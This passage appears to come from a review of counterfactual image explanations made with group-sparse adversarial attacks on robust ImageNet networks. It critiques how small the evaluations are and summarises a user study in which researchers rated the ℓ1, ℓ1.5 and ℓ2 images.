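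Heshmati and colleagues tested the group attacks on two robust ImageNet networks, a Swin-L Transformer and a ConvNeXt-L. These keep 59.56 and 58.22 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. They took two random images and attacked each with and without a target class. By their own judgement:

- ATOS always succeeded, and its changes resembled the new class.
- GSE's changes were more meaningful than StrAttack's, but the attack sometimes failed.
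- StrAttack always succeeded, but its changes were not always meaningful, as in a picture of a slug.
- FWnucl's changes looked like noise, and the attack sometimes failed.

FWnucl's result contrasts with the blur that Kazemi and colleagues described, although they used other networks and settings. In one case, the untargeted ATOS attack made both robust networks classify an image as "snail", but it changed the image differently for each network. Heshmati and colleagues take this as a sign that the changed images reflect how each network represents the class. The search may instead have ended at different solutions, which they could have checked by running the attack several times on the same network.

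Two images are far too few to rank four attacks, even if they were chosen at random. ATOS's developers also judged the results themselves, apparently knowing which attack had made each image. Because the method needs a robust network, its images explain that network, not the ordinary one a user may want to understand.

A counterfactual image is more convincing when it leads to a prediction that others can check. Boreiko and colleagues used ℓ1.5 images to find that an ImageNet classifier associates watermarks with the class "Granny Smith". They traced this association to a bias in the training images and showed that the bias also affects other ImageNet classifiers.

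### Asking people

No published study appears to include ratings of the StrAttack, FWnucl, GSE or ATOS perturbations by people other than the developers. User tests of counterfactual images are rare in general. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful, including an influential one with 26 participants.

The closest evidence comes from Boreiko and colleagues, who asked 18 machine-learning researchers whether the study's ℓ1, ℓ1.5 and ℓ2 images were realistic, whether they introduced meaningful features of the target class, and whether their changes were subtle yet understandable.

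| Judgement | ℓ1 | ℓ1.5 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The ℓ1 images, which had the sparsest changes, came last on both questions, as they had for realism. The ℓ2 images were as meaningful as the ℓ1.5 ones, although their changes spread into the background. So concentrating the changes can make an explanation worse, at least when it leaves single pixels with unnatural colours. Group attacks are meant to avoid this problem, but no one has tested whether independent viewers think they do.

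The study also shows the limits of a fixed budget. All three methods failed to produce a meaningful image when the task was to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat. The study's questions concern how the images look, so they do not test whether seeing the images helps someone predict the network's answers.

Recent work on counterfactual images has moved away from counting changed pixels. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) passes the original and altered images through a separate network and applies the Hoyer measure to the difference between their features. Turning brown hair blond changes thousands of pixels but ideally only a few features, so it can count as sparse by this measure. The paper also shows results for sixteen randomly drawn faces, including failed attempts to change the classifier's prediction.
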